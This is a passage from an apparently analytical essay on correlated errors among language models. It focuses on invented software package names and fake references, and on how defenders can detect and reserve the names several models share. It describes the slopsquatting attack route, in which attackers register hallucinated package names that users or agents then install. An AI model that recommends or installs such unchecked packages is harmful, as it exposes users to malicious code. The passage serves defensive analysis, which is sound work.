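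Whether such a loop would grow depends on how many new copies each published copy causes. If each causes an average of 0.5 more, one original leads to two copies in total, counting itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). At an average of 0.9 the total is ten, and above 1 it keeps growing. Deletions, filters and articles that expose the error all lower the average. No good estimate of this average exists for packages or references.

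Researchers could use Churilov's accidental release as a small test by giving the same prompts to models trained after it and checking whether the published names had become more common than the unpublished ones. A clear difference would be evidence of feedback, though training on a list of nonexistent names might also lead a model to avoid them.

### Finding and blocking shared errors

Shared errors are much easier for defenders to find. Suppose a tester asks a model the same question 100 times, and 5% of its answers contain an invented package. If the name is always the same, the tester has a 99.4% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If the 5% is divided equally among 50 names, the chance of seeing any particular name is only 9.5%.

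Shared errors are also easier to block. Reserving the 104 package names that all five models in Churilov's study invented would cover 42% of the study's mentions of invented packages, and nobody would have to wait for four companies to retrain their models. The benefit would be smaller for other questions, because the 42% comes from the same answers used to compile the list.

Registries already do some of this. When Churilov sent his earlier list to PyPI's security team, they told him that existing bans and naming rules left only 41 of the Python names open to registration. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names on that list.

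Attackers can find the shared names as easily as defenders can. Churilov's survey cost about $1,160 in model fees, which is little for either side. Defenders have an advantage because they can reserve or ban hundreds of names at once, but only if they look before attackers do.

Looking up a name can reveal that it was invented, whether one model produced it or five did. But a basic lookup shows only that something with that name exists. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, but it formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a tool that checked models' answers flagged package names as invented 179 times, but in about half of those cases the name existed on PyPI.

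Looking up a package name also doesn't protect against this attack once the attacker has registered the name, because the lookup then succeeds. A programmer should therefore also check who published the package, how old it is and whether the project's own website tells people to install it. Similarly, the fake Zenodo papers have genuine identifiers that lead to a real page, so a reader has to look up the journal as well.

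### When different models lower the risk

If people use several models instead of one, a single error should reach fewer of them. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose users are divided equally among m models, with a correlation of w between the errors of people who use the same model and b between those of people who use different ones. For a large group, the average correlation between two people is

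b + (w − b)/m

With w = 0.3 and an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation for a single model is about 12 points. Dividing users among four models with unrelated errors (b = 0) halves it to about 6 points. If b = 0.2, the standard deviation falls only to about 10 points.

Diversity should therefore help most where models invent different things, as they do with experts and most package names. An attacker who registered a name that only one model invents would reach only that model's users. Diversity does little about the 104 names that every model produced, which would be the most useful to an attacker.

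The alternatives also have to be nearly as accurate. If one model is wrong 5% of the time and three others 8%, dividing a thousand users equally among the four raises the expected number of wrong answers from 50 to about 73. Dividing them may still be worthwhile if the main worry is a disaster that hits everyone at once, but not if each error does the same small amount of harm.

Kim and colleagues' simulations show this trade-off. When all the firms used one randomly chosen model, they were worst at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best with recent models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than the errors of randomly selected models. But applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

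For a single user, the risk depends on how she combines the models' answers. If she acts only when two models independently name the same package, she will avoid most one-off inventions but not the shared ones. A vote among many models may still do worse than the best of them, as it did on Colombian law. If she lets an agent install whatever any of three models suggests, the extra models make her less safe. If each model has a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one suggestion is wrong rises to 14%.
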